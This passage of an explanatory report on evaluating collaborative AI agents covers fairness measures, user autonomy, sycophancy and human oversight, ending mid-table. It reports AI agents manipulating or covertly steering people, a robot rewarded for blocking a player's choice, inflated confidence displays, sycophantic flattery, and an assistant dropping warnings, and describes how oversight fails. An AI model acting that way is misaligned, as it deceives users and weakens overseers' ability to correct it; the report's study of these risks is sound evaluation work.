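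EASA set out design objectives for collaborative AI systems in a 2024 concept paper. A system should be able to propose alternatives and argue for them, ask the person to confirm certain decisions, and accept a new division of tasks. It should also alert the person to a poor decision when time is short. Evaluators can turn each objective into a test. For the last one, they could instruct a pilot in a simulator to choose an unsuitable runway, then measure how soon the system objects and whether a second pilot, who does not know about the plan, understands the objection.

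EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, would turn this approach into detailed specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Its requirements cover technical assurance, human factors and ethics. On human factors, applicants would have to consider the system's explanations and how the system and user share tasks and deal with errors. Consultation closed on 10 February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal would bind applicants until EASA adopted it.

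### What the two fields test and what they miss

Medical researchers can measure results in ways that aircraft designers cannot. Cancer is common enough for a large trial to count the cases that radiologists find and miss. Designers of large aircraft have to show that they expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Aviation therefore relies much more on analysing the design, controlling how engineers build it, and putting crews through rare emergencies in simulators.

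EASA's scheme is more precise than the FDA's draft about teamwork. It distinguishes cooperation from collaboration, so a developer can see which abilities to test, such as renegotiating a task or arguing for an alternative. The FDA's draft mostly covers whether a person understands and uses an output correctly, which suits a sepsis alert better than an assistant that revises orders in conversation. The hospital could borrow from both fields by rehearsing disagreements in a simulated clinic before counting errors in a real one.

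Neither field has a standard requirement to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Neither requires developers to ask users how they want to divide the work, even though a doctor who resents the division may stop reading the assistant's suggestions.

Both fields also find it easier to assess a system that stays the same. EASA's 2024 paper excludes systems that go on learning in service, and the FDA allows manufacturers to agree certain changes in advance. However, an assistant that keeps notes on each doctor's habits can change without any update to its model. After six months, it may have learned that one doctor dislikes warnings and started leaving them out. The hospital should therefore run the allergy and wrong-patient tests on a fresh copy and repeat them on assistants that doctors have used for months, with the stored notes in place.

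## Fairness between users and between members of a team

The hospital's assistant could pass its allergy tests and still serve some doctors badly. It might misread requests from a doctor whose first language isn't English, or move on before a slow typist has finished correcting an order. It might also work equally well for each doctor alone, yet keep the junior doctor waiting whenever the consultant needs it too. Evaluators have to test for unequal performance between users and unequal treatment within a team, because an agent can pass one test and fail the other.

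### Does the agent work equally well for different people?

The simplest measure of fairness is the best-served group's success rate minus the worst-served group's. Evaluators should report this gap alongside the worst-served group's success rate, because an agent that serves every group badly can still have a small gap.

| Agent | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Worst-off group's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
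| A | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 75% |
| B | 92% | 84% | 8 points | 84% |

Agent A has no gap, but both groups do better with agent B.

Neither measure captures effort. If two groups each finish 90% of their tasks, but one needs twelve messages per task and the other five, the agent is not serving them equally. A trial should therefore also record time and corrections, especially for people who use a screen reader or type slowly. When groups differ in skill, it should also record what each achieves without the agent. If novices go from finishing 40% of their tasks to 60% with the agent, and experts go from 80% to 90%, the agent has narrowed the gap from 40 points to 30.

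In the online shopping trial described earlier, the agent's success rate was about 11 percentage points lower with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English across all ages. The gap persisted after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% with Standard American English speakers, though participants' own mistakes may explain some of those errors.

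Evaluators can separate the effect of wording from the effect of the person by giving the agent the same request in different words. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in the Request* with email assistants built on GPT-5.6 Terra. They rewrote each request in several styles and varieties of English, and checked that the task stayed the same in every version. The table shows the success rate with the original wording and the change, in percentage points, for some of the rewrites. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

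| Wording | Answering questions from an email archive | Conversations that require tools | Office email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |

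In an indirect request, a person hints at what they want, as in "I'm not sure whether Thursday's meeting has moved". With indirect and formal requests, the agents mainly left out necessary actions rather than taking wrong ones. A user could easily miss these omissions, because the reply may still sound helpful.

The table does not measure how well the agents serve actual speakers of these varieties, because a program produced the dialect versions from grammatical rules. Chen and colleagues describe these versions as stress tests. The asterisks are also not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. The method is still a cheap way to find problems before recruiting people.

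A user's fluency also affects the quality of the writing they get from a model. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on about 191,000 versions of prompts for writing tasks. The models mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, though not its misspellings, and gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent prompts. A writing agent could therefore give a less fluent employee a weaker draft, and colleagues might blame the employee for it.

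### How many people a comparison needs

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ in two separate groups, with one task per person, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

As before, 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing a rate of 90% from one of 80% takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 people in each group. Distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680 in each group. With 40 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect a drop from 90% only if the rate falls to about 65% or lower.

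Differences that affect small groups are hard to detect. Suppose a company can recruit 50 users with a certain disability and 500 without it. If the true success rates are 80% and 90%, the trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting an unlimited number of people without the disability would raise that to just 42%. The company would do better to give the 50 people more tasks each, examine every failure, and ask them what went wrong. But as with the hospital's doctors, extra tasks add less information than extra people.

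Finding no significant gap between groups does not show that they are equal. The evaluators should decide how large a gap they would tolerate, then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger. If both groups truly succeed 90% of the time, evaluators using a one-sided 5% test need about 445 people in each group to show that one is no more than five percentage points behind the other.

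Comparing many groups can also produce gaps that are due only to chance. If ten groups of 200 people all have a true success rate of 85%, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about eight percentage points on average. Evaluators should therefore confirm any unexpected gap with new participants.

### Who gets the agent's help inside a team?

Within a team, the evaluators have to record what each member receives. An agent can distribute several things:

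| What the agent distributes | What to record for each member | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Minutes of help and share of requests answered | Someone who has given up asking |
| Interruptions | Unrequested messages per hour | Whether the messages were useful |
| Tasks | Number and type of tasks | One person getting all the dull ones |
| Waiting | Total wait and longest wait | What the person could do meanwhile |
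| Credit | Share of their accepted ideas that the agent attributes to them | Ideas the agent never passed on |

Evaluators can test whether status affects these figures by swapping the names and job titles on two otherwise identical requests and checking whether the agent's response changes.

A single index can summarise how unequal the shares are. Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, use one that runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything. In a team of three, it equals the largest share minus the smallest. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of two and would stop at 0.5, but the reported results fit the full range.)

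Choi and Nixon compared 37 teams of three people with 37 teams of two people and an AI built on GPT-4o. Inequality in the number of words each member wrote was 0.39 in the human teams and 0.64 in the mixed teams. But the second figure counts the AI as a member, and the AI wrote far more than anyone else, so it does not show that the two people contributed less equally. To measure fairness between people, evaluators should leave the agent out of the calculation.

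Counting words also does not show whose ideas the team used. Choi and Nixon tried to measure this by checking whether later messages resembled or endorsed an earlier one. In simulated conversations where the team ignored one speaker's ideas, the measure barely distinguished that speaker from the others, partly because teammates repeated the ideas to reject them. For now, a person should read at least a sample of the conversations.

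The team's score can hide unequal treatment. Suppose an agent prepares 12 planning applications an hour and assigns each one to Ana, Ben or Chloe to decide. Each decision takes ten minutes, and Ana gets 95% right, Ben 90% and Chloe 70%.

| How the agent allocates applications | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Correct decisions per hour | Chloe's waiting time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10.2 | 20 minutes |
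| For the highest team score | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11.1 | 60 minutes |
| For the highest score, with at least 3 each | 6 | 3 | 3 | 10.5 | 30 minutes |

Switching from the equal allocation to the highest-scoring one raises the team's score by 9% and leaves Chloe with nothing to do. The average waiting time stays at 20 minutes per person, so a report that gave only averages would show a clear improvement.

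### How people respond to unequal allocation by machines

Most of the direct evidence comes from games. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019), 282 people played a shared game of Tetris in pairs. An algorithm decided who would place the next seven blocks, and guaranteed each player at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns, depending on the version. In the 25% version, each player had one reserved turn in every four. The algorithm gave the other two to whoever had the higher average score after adding a bonus, which shrank as a player took more turns, so that a player with few turns had a chance to show improvement.

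Weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% guarantee than with a 25% guarantee (p = 0.037). The difference between 50% and 25% was not quite significant. Fairer allocation did not significantly change team scores, though the median score was higher. Some weaker players accepted having fewer turns because their partner was better. This fits equity theory, which holds that people think rewards are fair when they match contributions.

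Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022) later tested a much greater inequality in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*. They assigned 116 pairs to an equal split of the Tetris blocks or a 90:10 split, choosing the favoured player at random. On a five-point scale, people who got 10% rated the fairness of the distribution at 2.81, compared with 3.66 for an equal split and 3.84 for those who got 90%. People who got 10% also felt less close to their partner than people with an equal share did. Fairness ratings did not depend on whether players believed a person or an AI was allocating the blocks.

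Yet the unequal teams scored higher, averaging 896 points compared with 548 for the equal teams. Skill cannot explain the difference, because the favoured player was chosen at random. Players on the equal teams, who alternated single blocks, may have disrupted each other's plans. The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest for pairs who believed an AI was in charge, where the estimated advantage of unequal teams was 194 points with a standard error of 175.

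People can object to favouritism even when they benefit from it. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 40 people played Space Invaders against one robot while another robot helped both sides. On average, they rated the helper's fairness 3.48 out of 5 when it helped equally and about 1.6 when it favoured one side for half the game. Players it favoured rated it somewhat higher than players it did not, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Ratings also changed during play, dropping from 3.28 at the midpoint to 1.82 at the end when the helper became unfair in the second half, so evaluators should ask about fairness more than once during a trial.

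Recent experiments with language models have mostly examined who speaks and who is heard. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group had one discussion without AI and two with different AI facilitators. People preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But turns were no more evenly spread, with a variance within groups of 2.22 without AI and 2.39 and 2.14 with the two facilitators. Asking people whether they felt included would therefore have been misleading about how evenly they took part.

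An agent can also increase a team member's participation while making their experience worse. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI relayed the junior member's views, participation rose, but the junior members felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages that came from an AI, so the juniors felt ignored. When the AI made its own counterarguments instead, junior members were more satisfied and felt less isolated. The result needs to be replicated, since the experiment had only 24 groups across three conditions, but it is a good reason to ask the people an agent is supposed to help about their experience.

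Language models can also allocate work themselves, as in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), where they assigned paid tasks to team members with different abilities and costs. Appeals to fairness made the allocation only modestly fairer and worked less well than direct incentives, so a developer cannot assume that telling a model to be fair will be enough. A model's judgement also cannot replace the team's. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models were more likely than people to make swaps that benefited both sides, but less likely to make swaps that helped the other side and hurt their own.

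### Why the definitions conflict

Equal treatment, equal results and help according to need all sound fair, but they lead to different decisions when people get different results from the same help. In the planning team, equal treatment gives everyone four applications, and Ana gets 3.8 right while Chloe gets 2.8. For equal results, each person would need about 3.3 correct decisions an hour. Chloe would have to receive 4.8 of the 12 applications, more than anyone else, and the team's total would fall to 10.0 correct decisions. Under help according to need, the applications might stay evenly divided, but the agent would spend its spare time checking Chloe's work and Ana would get less help.

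Similar conflicts arise between groups of users. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun et al., 2025) lists several formal definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group, while equalised opportunity requires the same rate among people who qualify for one. Suppose an agent handles refunds, and 60% of claims from one group are valid but only 30% from another. An agent that made no mistakes would satisfy equalised opportunity but not demographic parity. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to reject valid claims or pay invalid ones. But if the second group makes more invalid claims because the refund policy is badly translated, accurate decisions alone would not fix that unfairness.

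A manager might object to equal allocation because the planning team exists to decide applications correctly, and everyone, including Chloe, benefits when it does. This argument is persuasive in an emergency, when few patients would want a surgical team to share the difficult steps equally, but it is weaker in ordinary work. Chloe benefits only if the team really shares the rewards, and even then she loses practice and recognition. If practice raised her accuracy from 70% to 90%, equal allocation would produce 11.0 correct decisions an hour, almost the same as the 11.1 achieved by leaving her idle, but an agent that stops giving her work will never discover this.

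The experiments also provide little support for the manager's view, since teams did not score significantly higher when the Tetris algorithm favoured the better player. A reasonable default is to guarantee everyone a minimum, let the agent favour stronger members only above it, and require a specific reason, such as a risk to patients, for going below it.

### What to decide before testing

Besides any legal duties on bias, the evaluators should add these choices to the trial's written plan:

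- **The groups.** They should list the languages, dialects, ages, disabilities and levels of skill among the expected users, and ask participants to describe themselves instead of guessing. Some combinations need their own results, since the shopping agent did worst with older speakers of African American Vernacular English.
- **The limits for users.** For example, every group must succeed at least 85% of the time, and no group may be more than ten points behind another. The evaluators should also say what they will do about groups too small to test properly.
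- **The rule within the team.** For the planning team, this could be at least three applications an hour each and no wait longer than 15 minutes, with any remaining work going to whoever is most accurate.
- **Whose request comes first.** Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an agent serving several people as maximising a weighted sum of how well it serves each one. Somebody has to set those weights. In their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The tests gave priority to senior staff, but Yang and colleagues warn against copying that rule, because it can reinforce existing inequalities of power. They recommend an explicit policy and a way for users to contest the agent's decisions.
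- **The response to a failure.** A gap between users might limit the release to the groups the agent serves well, but that would deny the others its benefits. If one member of a team is left idle, the developer can often change the allocation rule and repeat the test. The evaluators should name the person who will make that decision, and include members of the worst-served group in the discussion.

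## Whether the agent leaves people's choices their own

An agent can treat every member of a planning team fairly and still make too many of their decisions. User autonomy is a person's ability to set their own aims, make their own decisions and act on them, including by refusing or overriding the agent. Any agent that works with people influences them, so evaluators have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable before they can test for the unacceptable kinds.

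### Influence is part of working together

A cook who puts an onion on the counter changes what their partner is likely to do next, and an assistant that lists three treatments changes which ones a doctor considers. Changing the confidence score that an AI system displays has also changed people's judgments, according to research cited in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026). AI can also affect how team members deal with each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) describes two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI affected a team's shared language, what its members paid attention to, and how cohesive they were.

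Some developers now design agents to influence their partners. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explores how an agent in the game Overcooked can learn to change a partner's strategy from recordings of people playing together. For example, the agent might lead a partner who is better at plating and serving soup to take over those jobs. *From Following to Leading* (2026), a thesis on multi-agent teams, treats shaping teammates' behaviour as part of being a good collaborator.

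### What separates influence from manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways of changing what people think or do. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Nudging changes how choices are arranged, and coercion takes choices away.

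These definitions are hard to turn into a single test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) emphasises covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, because they cannot consent to influence they don't notice. But guilt-tripping a friend into giving to charity is manipulation even if the friend notices it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses guilt-tripping as an example of influence that bypasses rational thought, but argues that bypassing rational thought also fails as a test, because it misses some manipulation and includes some harmless influence. A fire alarm, for instance, gets people out of a building without any deliberation.

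Evaluators will do better to ask several questions together:

| Question | Acceptable in a planning agent | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the influence disclosed? | A note explains that the agent ranks options by cost | The ranking looks neutral but favours one contractor |
| Does it work through reasons? | The agent cites a flood map that the planner can check | The agent invents a deadline to hurry the planner |
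| Can the person refuse? | One click restores the planner's version | The agent repeats a proposal until the planner gives in |
| Whose aims does it serve? | Aims that the planner or the team has chosen | The developer's target for daily use |

An agent can manipulate people even when its aims are good, though one bad answer doesn't prove that it has. Gao and colleagues' method decides when to consult a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It minimises prediction errors plus the cost of the person's time, and it can show the person an adjusted confidence score. Suppose doctors make the fewest mistakes when a program that is 80% sure displays 95%. The doctors also want accuracy, but the display misleads them, and they will trust the program too much when it is wrong. A developer who objects to this has to rule it out explicitly, because the objective counts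 only errors and the cost of people's time.

### An agent that steers towards high scores

Sheng and Paleja's cooking agent, which learned to steer teams towards patterns of play that had scored well, does poorly on most of these questions. Nobody told the players about the steering. The agent and players could not talk, so the agent could not give reasons and had to influence players through what it did in the kitchen, much as a nudge works through a person's surroundings. A player could refuse a hand-over by leaving an onion on the counter, but could not switch the steering off. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, refusing could also lose the team points.

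The agent's aim is easier to defend, since the players had also agreed to try for a high score. But Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the patterns it learned may not include the kinds of cooperation people would prefer, which limits what steering can achieve. The agent's steering in the game is therefore closer to an undisclosed nudge than to manipulation. An office agent that steered planners towards whatever had scored well before would be harder to defend, because the planners may disagree with how their work is scored.

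*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example of how an agent could override a person's choice. A player prefers delivering soups, but the team would score more if they delivered onions, because three onions can go out for every plate. Training a robot on the score would reward it for blocking the plates until the player gives up and switches. The score would go up without reflecting that the player had lost the job they wanted. Training the robot to serve only the player's original preference may instead discourage them from trying anything new.

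A release trial should measure such an agent's effect on people, which is more useful to evaluators than whether it "intends" to influence them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites an account in which a system intends an outcome if it could act otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce it, and benefits from it. While Sheng and Paleja's artificial teams were being trained, a program predicted whether each action would prompt a teammate to follow up. The finished agent learned by copying the actions of other trained agents and makes no such prediction before it acts. A developer could therefore argue that it intends nothing, but its partners would feel the same influence either way.

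Another design lets people control the agent's behaviour. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people can set each of three behaviours of an Overcooked agent (putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it) to "Encourage", "Neutral" or "Discourage". People then know what the agent is trying to do and can change it. Evaluators can check whether the agent does less of what people discourage.

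### Measuring autonomy before release

**Decisions with and without the agent.** Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read information cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and chose whether to commit to an action and whether to commit money. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, while others talked to one with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. The cards were also one-sided, so comparing them with the chats isolates what the conversation added.

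The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour, and its effects differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Counting suspicious phrases in transcripts therefore can't replace a trial. Evaluators should still record these phrases, because an attempt to manipulate someone is a fault even if it fails.

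A company could adapt the method to its planning agent. Suppose 300 planners choose between a bypass and a bus lane. A hundred of them work alone, and 55% choose the bypass. Another hundred work with an agent set to favour the bypass, and 70% choose it. The last hundred work with an agent set to favour the bus lane, and 40% choose the bypass. Reversing the agent's position therefore changes the share choosing the bypass by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 43. Good arguments may account for some of this, so the company could give two more groups the same arguments as plain lists, one list for each side. If the share differs by only five points between these two groups, most of the agent's influence comes from something other than its arguments.

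**Refusing, overriding and leaving.** If people rarely override the agent in a trial, they may agree with it or have given up arguing with it. Evaluators can find out by instructing some participants to reject a proposal, take over a task halfway through, or stop using the agent. They should record how long this takes, whether the agent restores its own version, and whether its later help gets worse. They should also check for penalties outside the software, because staff are not free to reject suggestions if a manager's dashboard counts rejections against them.

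Evaluators can test for covert influence by asking participants what they think the agent was trying to get them to do. The evaluators should then explain what it was really doing and ask whether anyone objects. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking people whether they are aware of a system's behaviour, but warns that covertness is hard to establish.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could give them false beliefs about the forest, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view. In a trial of the planning agent, experts could mark in advance the questions of value in each report, which facts alone cannot settle, such as how many new homes would justify losing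 a wood. Evaluators would then count how often the agent asks the planner about these questions, states an assumption that the planner can change, or decides without telling the planner. They should also count unnecessary questions.

**Unaided skill.** Evaluators can test how well people work without the agent, before the trial and again after several weeks of use, and compare them with a similar group that never had it. If users fall from 80 points to 76 while the other group rises from 80 to 83, the agent has lowered its users' scores by about seven points. Whether that matters depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who have GPS lose no power over their lives when they can no longer navigate by the stars. A planner who can no longer tell whether a report reflects their own priorities has lost some of that power. The skills people need to supervise the agent require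 a separate test.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willingly shape their future by acting in their environment. It scores 25 language models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | The simulated request | Average score | Some individual results |
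|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | 62.2% to 81.4% for four of the newest models |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Contains one false statement | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
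| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7% |

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate requests and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and used a clustering program to select 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, then graded each reply by deducting points from 10. In one test, a student asks why a statistic called adjusted R-squared keeps falling as they add variables, and asks the assistant not to explain it directly. A reply that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions scored 10, while one that gave the explanation had 18 points deducted and scored 0.

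The researchers also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The o3 grades had an alpha of 0.58 with the average human score, while individual people averaged 0.32 with the rest of the group. The o3 grades therefore reflect the average opinion fairly well, but people often disagree about what supporting someone's agency means.

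Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on Avoid Value Manipulation, so an evaluator should look at each behaviour separately. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. On Maintain Social Boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Each test consists of one English message and one reply, so it can't show whether an agent gradually takes over a shared document or ignores a correction ten minutes later. Sturgeon and colleagues also discourage developers from trying to maximise the scores. Evaluators of a collaborative agent could use the six behaviours as a checklist and write longer tests with real users for the ones that matter in their field.

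### When satisfied users are worse off

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with people or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 11,587 personal questions and statements. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 online forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these.

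The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Others discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. In each experiment, the AI either endorsed the person's behaviour or disapproved of it. The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales from people who received endorsing replies differed from those of the other participants.

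| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless preferred the flattering AI. In the live chat, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's opinion of it without reducing its effect on their judgment. Telling people that an agent is an AI therefore gives them little protection, although the experiment did not test a more specific warning, such as "this assistant tends to agree with you".

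The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproving replies making people more apologetic. In the live chats, it is also hard to know who was in the right. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence of distorted judgment, because a crowd had already judged the person to be at fault.

Sharma and colleagues looked for related problems in real use by having language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted three kinds of "disempowerment potential": conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, those in which people left value judgments to Claude, and those in which they left personal decisions or actions to it. Among severe cases, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind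 appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development.

These rates measure risk, and most of the conversations may have done no harm. Clear signs of harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never return to the conversation to say so.

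In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three kinds. Ratings were well below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values, since many of them expressed regret. But they were above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they hadn't noticed. Satisfaction ratings may therefore reveal only the harm that people recognise.

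### How training on ratings can reward the harm

Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two replies people will favour, then train the assistant to produce replies that score well on it. If 60% of people prefer a flattering reply and 40% prefer a candid one, the flattering reply gets the higher Bradley-Terry score. An assistant trained only to maximise that score will always flatter, including the 40% who wanted candour. If flattered users return more often, the next set of ratings may contain even fewer objections to flattery.

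Sharma and colleagues tested part of this mechanism. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from a model, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best. Having more replies to choose from hardly changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. The preference model neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse, as raw user ratings might have. The grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

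A release trial can check for the same problem by giving participants a draft report with a serious flaw and randomly assigning them an agent that either praises the draft or points out the flaw. If people prefer the agent that praises the draft but write worse reports with it, the developer should not train on those ratings.

### Should an agent do what people ask or slow them down?

Some people argue that an agent should follow what its users say they want. An experienced planner may leave a request vague on purpose because they would rather get a quick draft than answer three questions. Sharma and colleagues add that an AI can disempower people by replacing their values with its own, even when the aim is good. They also accept that people can reasonably defer to others, as patients do to doctors.

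The opposing view is that some friction, such as a question or a pause before an important step, protects people's judgment. The sycophancy experiments partly support this, because people preferred replies that made them less willing to put things right. Sharma and colleagues' evidence of regret is more persuasive because it relies on people's own standards. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives later wrote things like "it wasn't me". But such cases were rare and mostly involved personal relationships, so they are weak evidence about office work.

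The tests in HumanAgencyBench conflict in the same way. Sturgeon and colleagues found that xAI's models did well on the behaviours that mostly involve following instructions, but worst on Defer Important Decisions and Maintain Social Boundaries, which require resisting what the user asks for. A developer can't fully satisfy both kinds of test by making an agent more obedient or more cautious.

None of these three studies tested whether friction leads to decisions that people are happier with later. A developer could test this by randomly assigning each planner either an agent that simply follows instructions or one that asks a question before each important choice of values. A month later, the planners would review their decisions and say which ones they would still make. If the questions made no difference, the developer should remove them.

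Until there is better evidence, the agent should follow people's wishes about how to divide the work and which values to apply, and save friction, such as questions that slow the person down, for decisions that are hard to reverse. Friction also influences people, so it should meet the same standards as other forms of influence. The agent should explain why it is asking and let the person dismiss the question. This applies when the user bears the consequences, but if someone else does, as in the hospital's allergy cases, the agent should object however annoyed the user becomes.

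## Testing whether people can oversee the agent

Many release decisions rest on the assumption that the person working with an AI agent, such as a doctor, will catch its mistakes. Evaluators can test that assumption by measuring how often people catch the agent's errors.

### What the overseer has to do

Suppose the hospital's assistant restores a dose that the doctor has already corrected. The doctor has to notice that the number has changed, understand that the old dose is dangerous for this patient, decide to stop the order, and cancel it before a nurse gives the injection. If she succeeds at each step 90% of the time, she stops only about 66% (0.9⁴) of such errors.

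*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the result. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing from the screen, or because the overseer overlooks or misreads it. Intervention can fail because she lacks the authority or skill to act, or because no useful action is available in time. Evaluators should record which of these happened, since each needs a different fix. For example, a clearer screen helps a doctor who didn't see the new dose, but not one who saw it and couldn't cancel the order.

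In this case the doctor is both the assistant's teammate and its overseer, which makes every step harder. She is listening to the patient while the assistant works, so she has less attention left to notice a changed number. She also tends to see the assistant's suggestion before she has formed her own view. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people then notice evidence that fits the suggestion more readily than evidence against it. They add that the two roles can conflict. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and check an AI system for unfairness may be reluctant to interview people the system ranked low. A doctor with a full waiting room has a similar reason to approve an order quickly.

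On the other hand, unlike an outside reviewer, the doctor knows the patient. To find out which effect is larger, evaluators can show the same faulty orders to doctors who work with the assistant and to doctors who only review its output.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The examples and checks in this table apply these conditions to the hospital.

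| Condition | Meaning | How the doctor could lack it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or its effects | The cancel button responds only after the order has reached the nurse | Time a cancellation from click to effect |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and the remedies | The screen shows the new dose but not that it has changed | Pause the session and ask what the assistant has just done |
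| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task | She is in the tenth hour of a shift | Compare the start and end of a shift |
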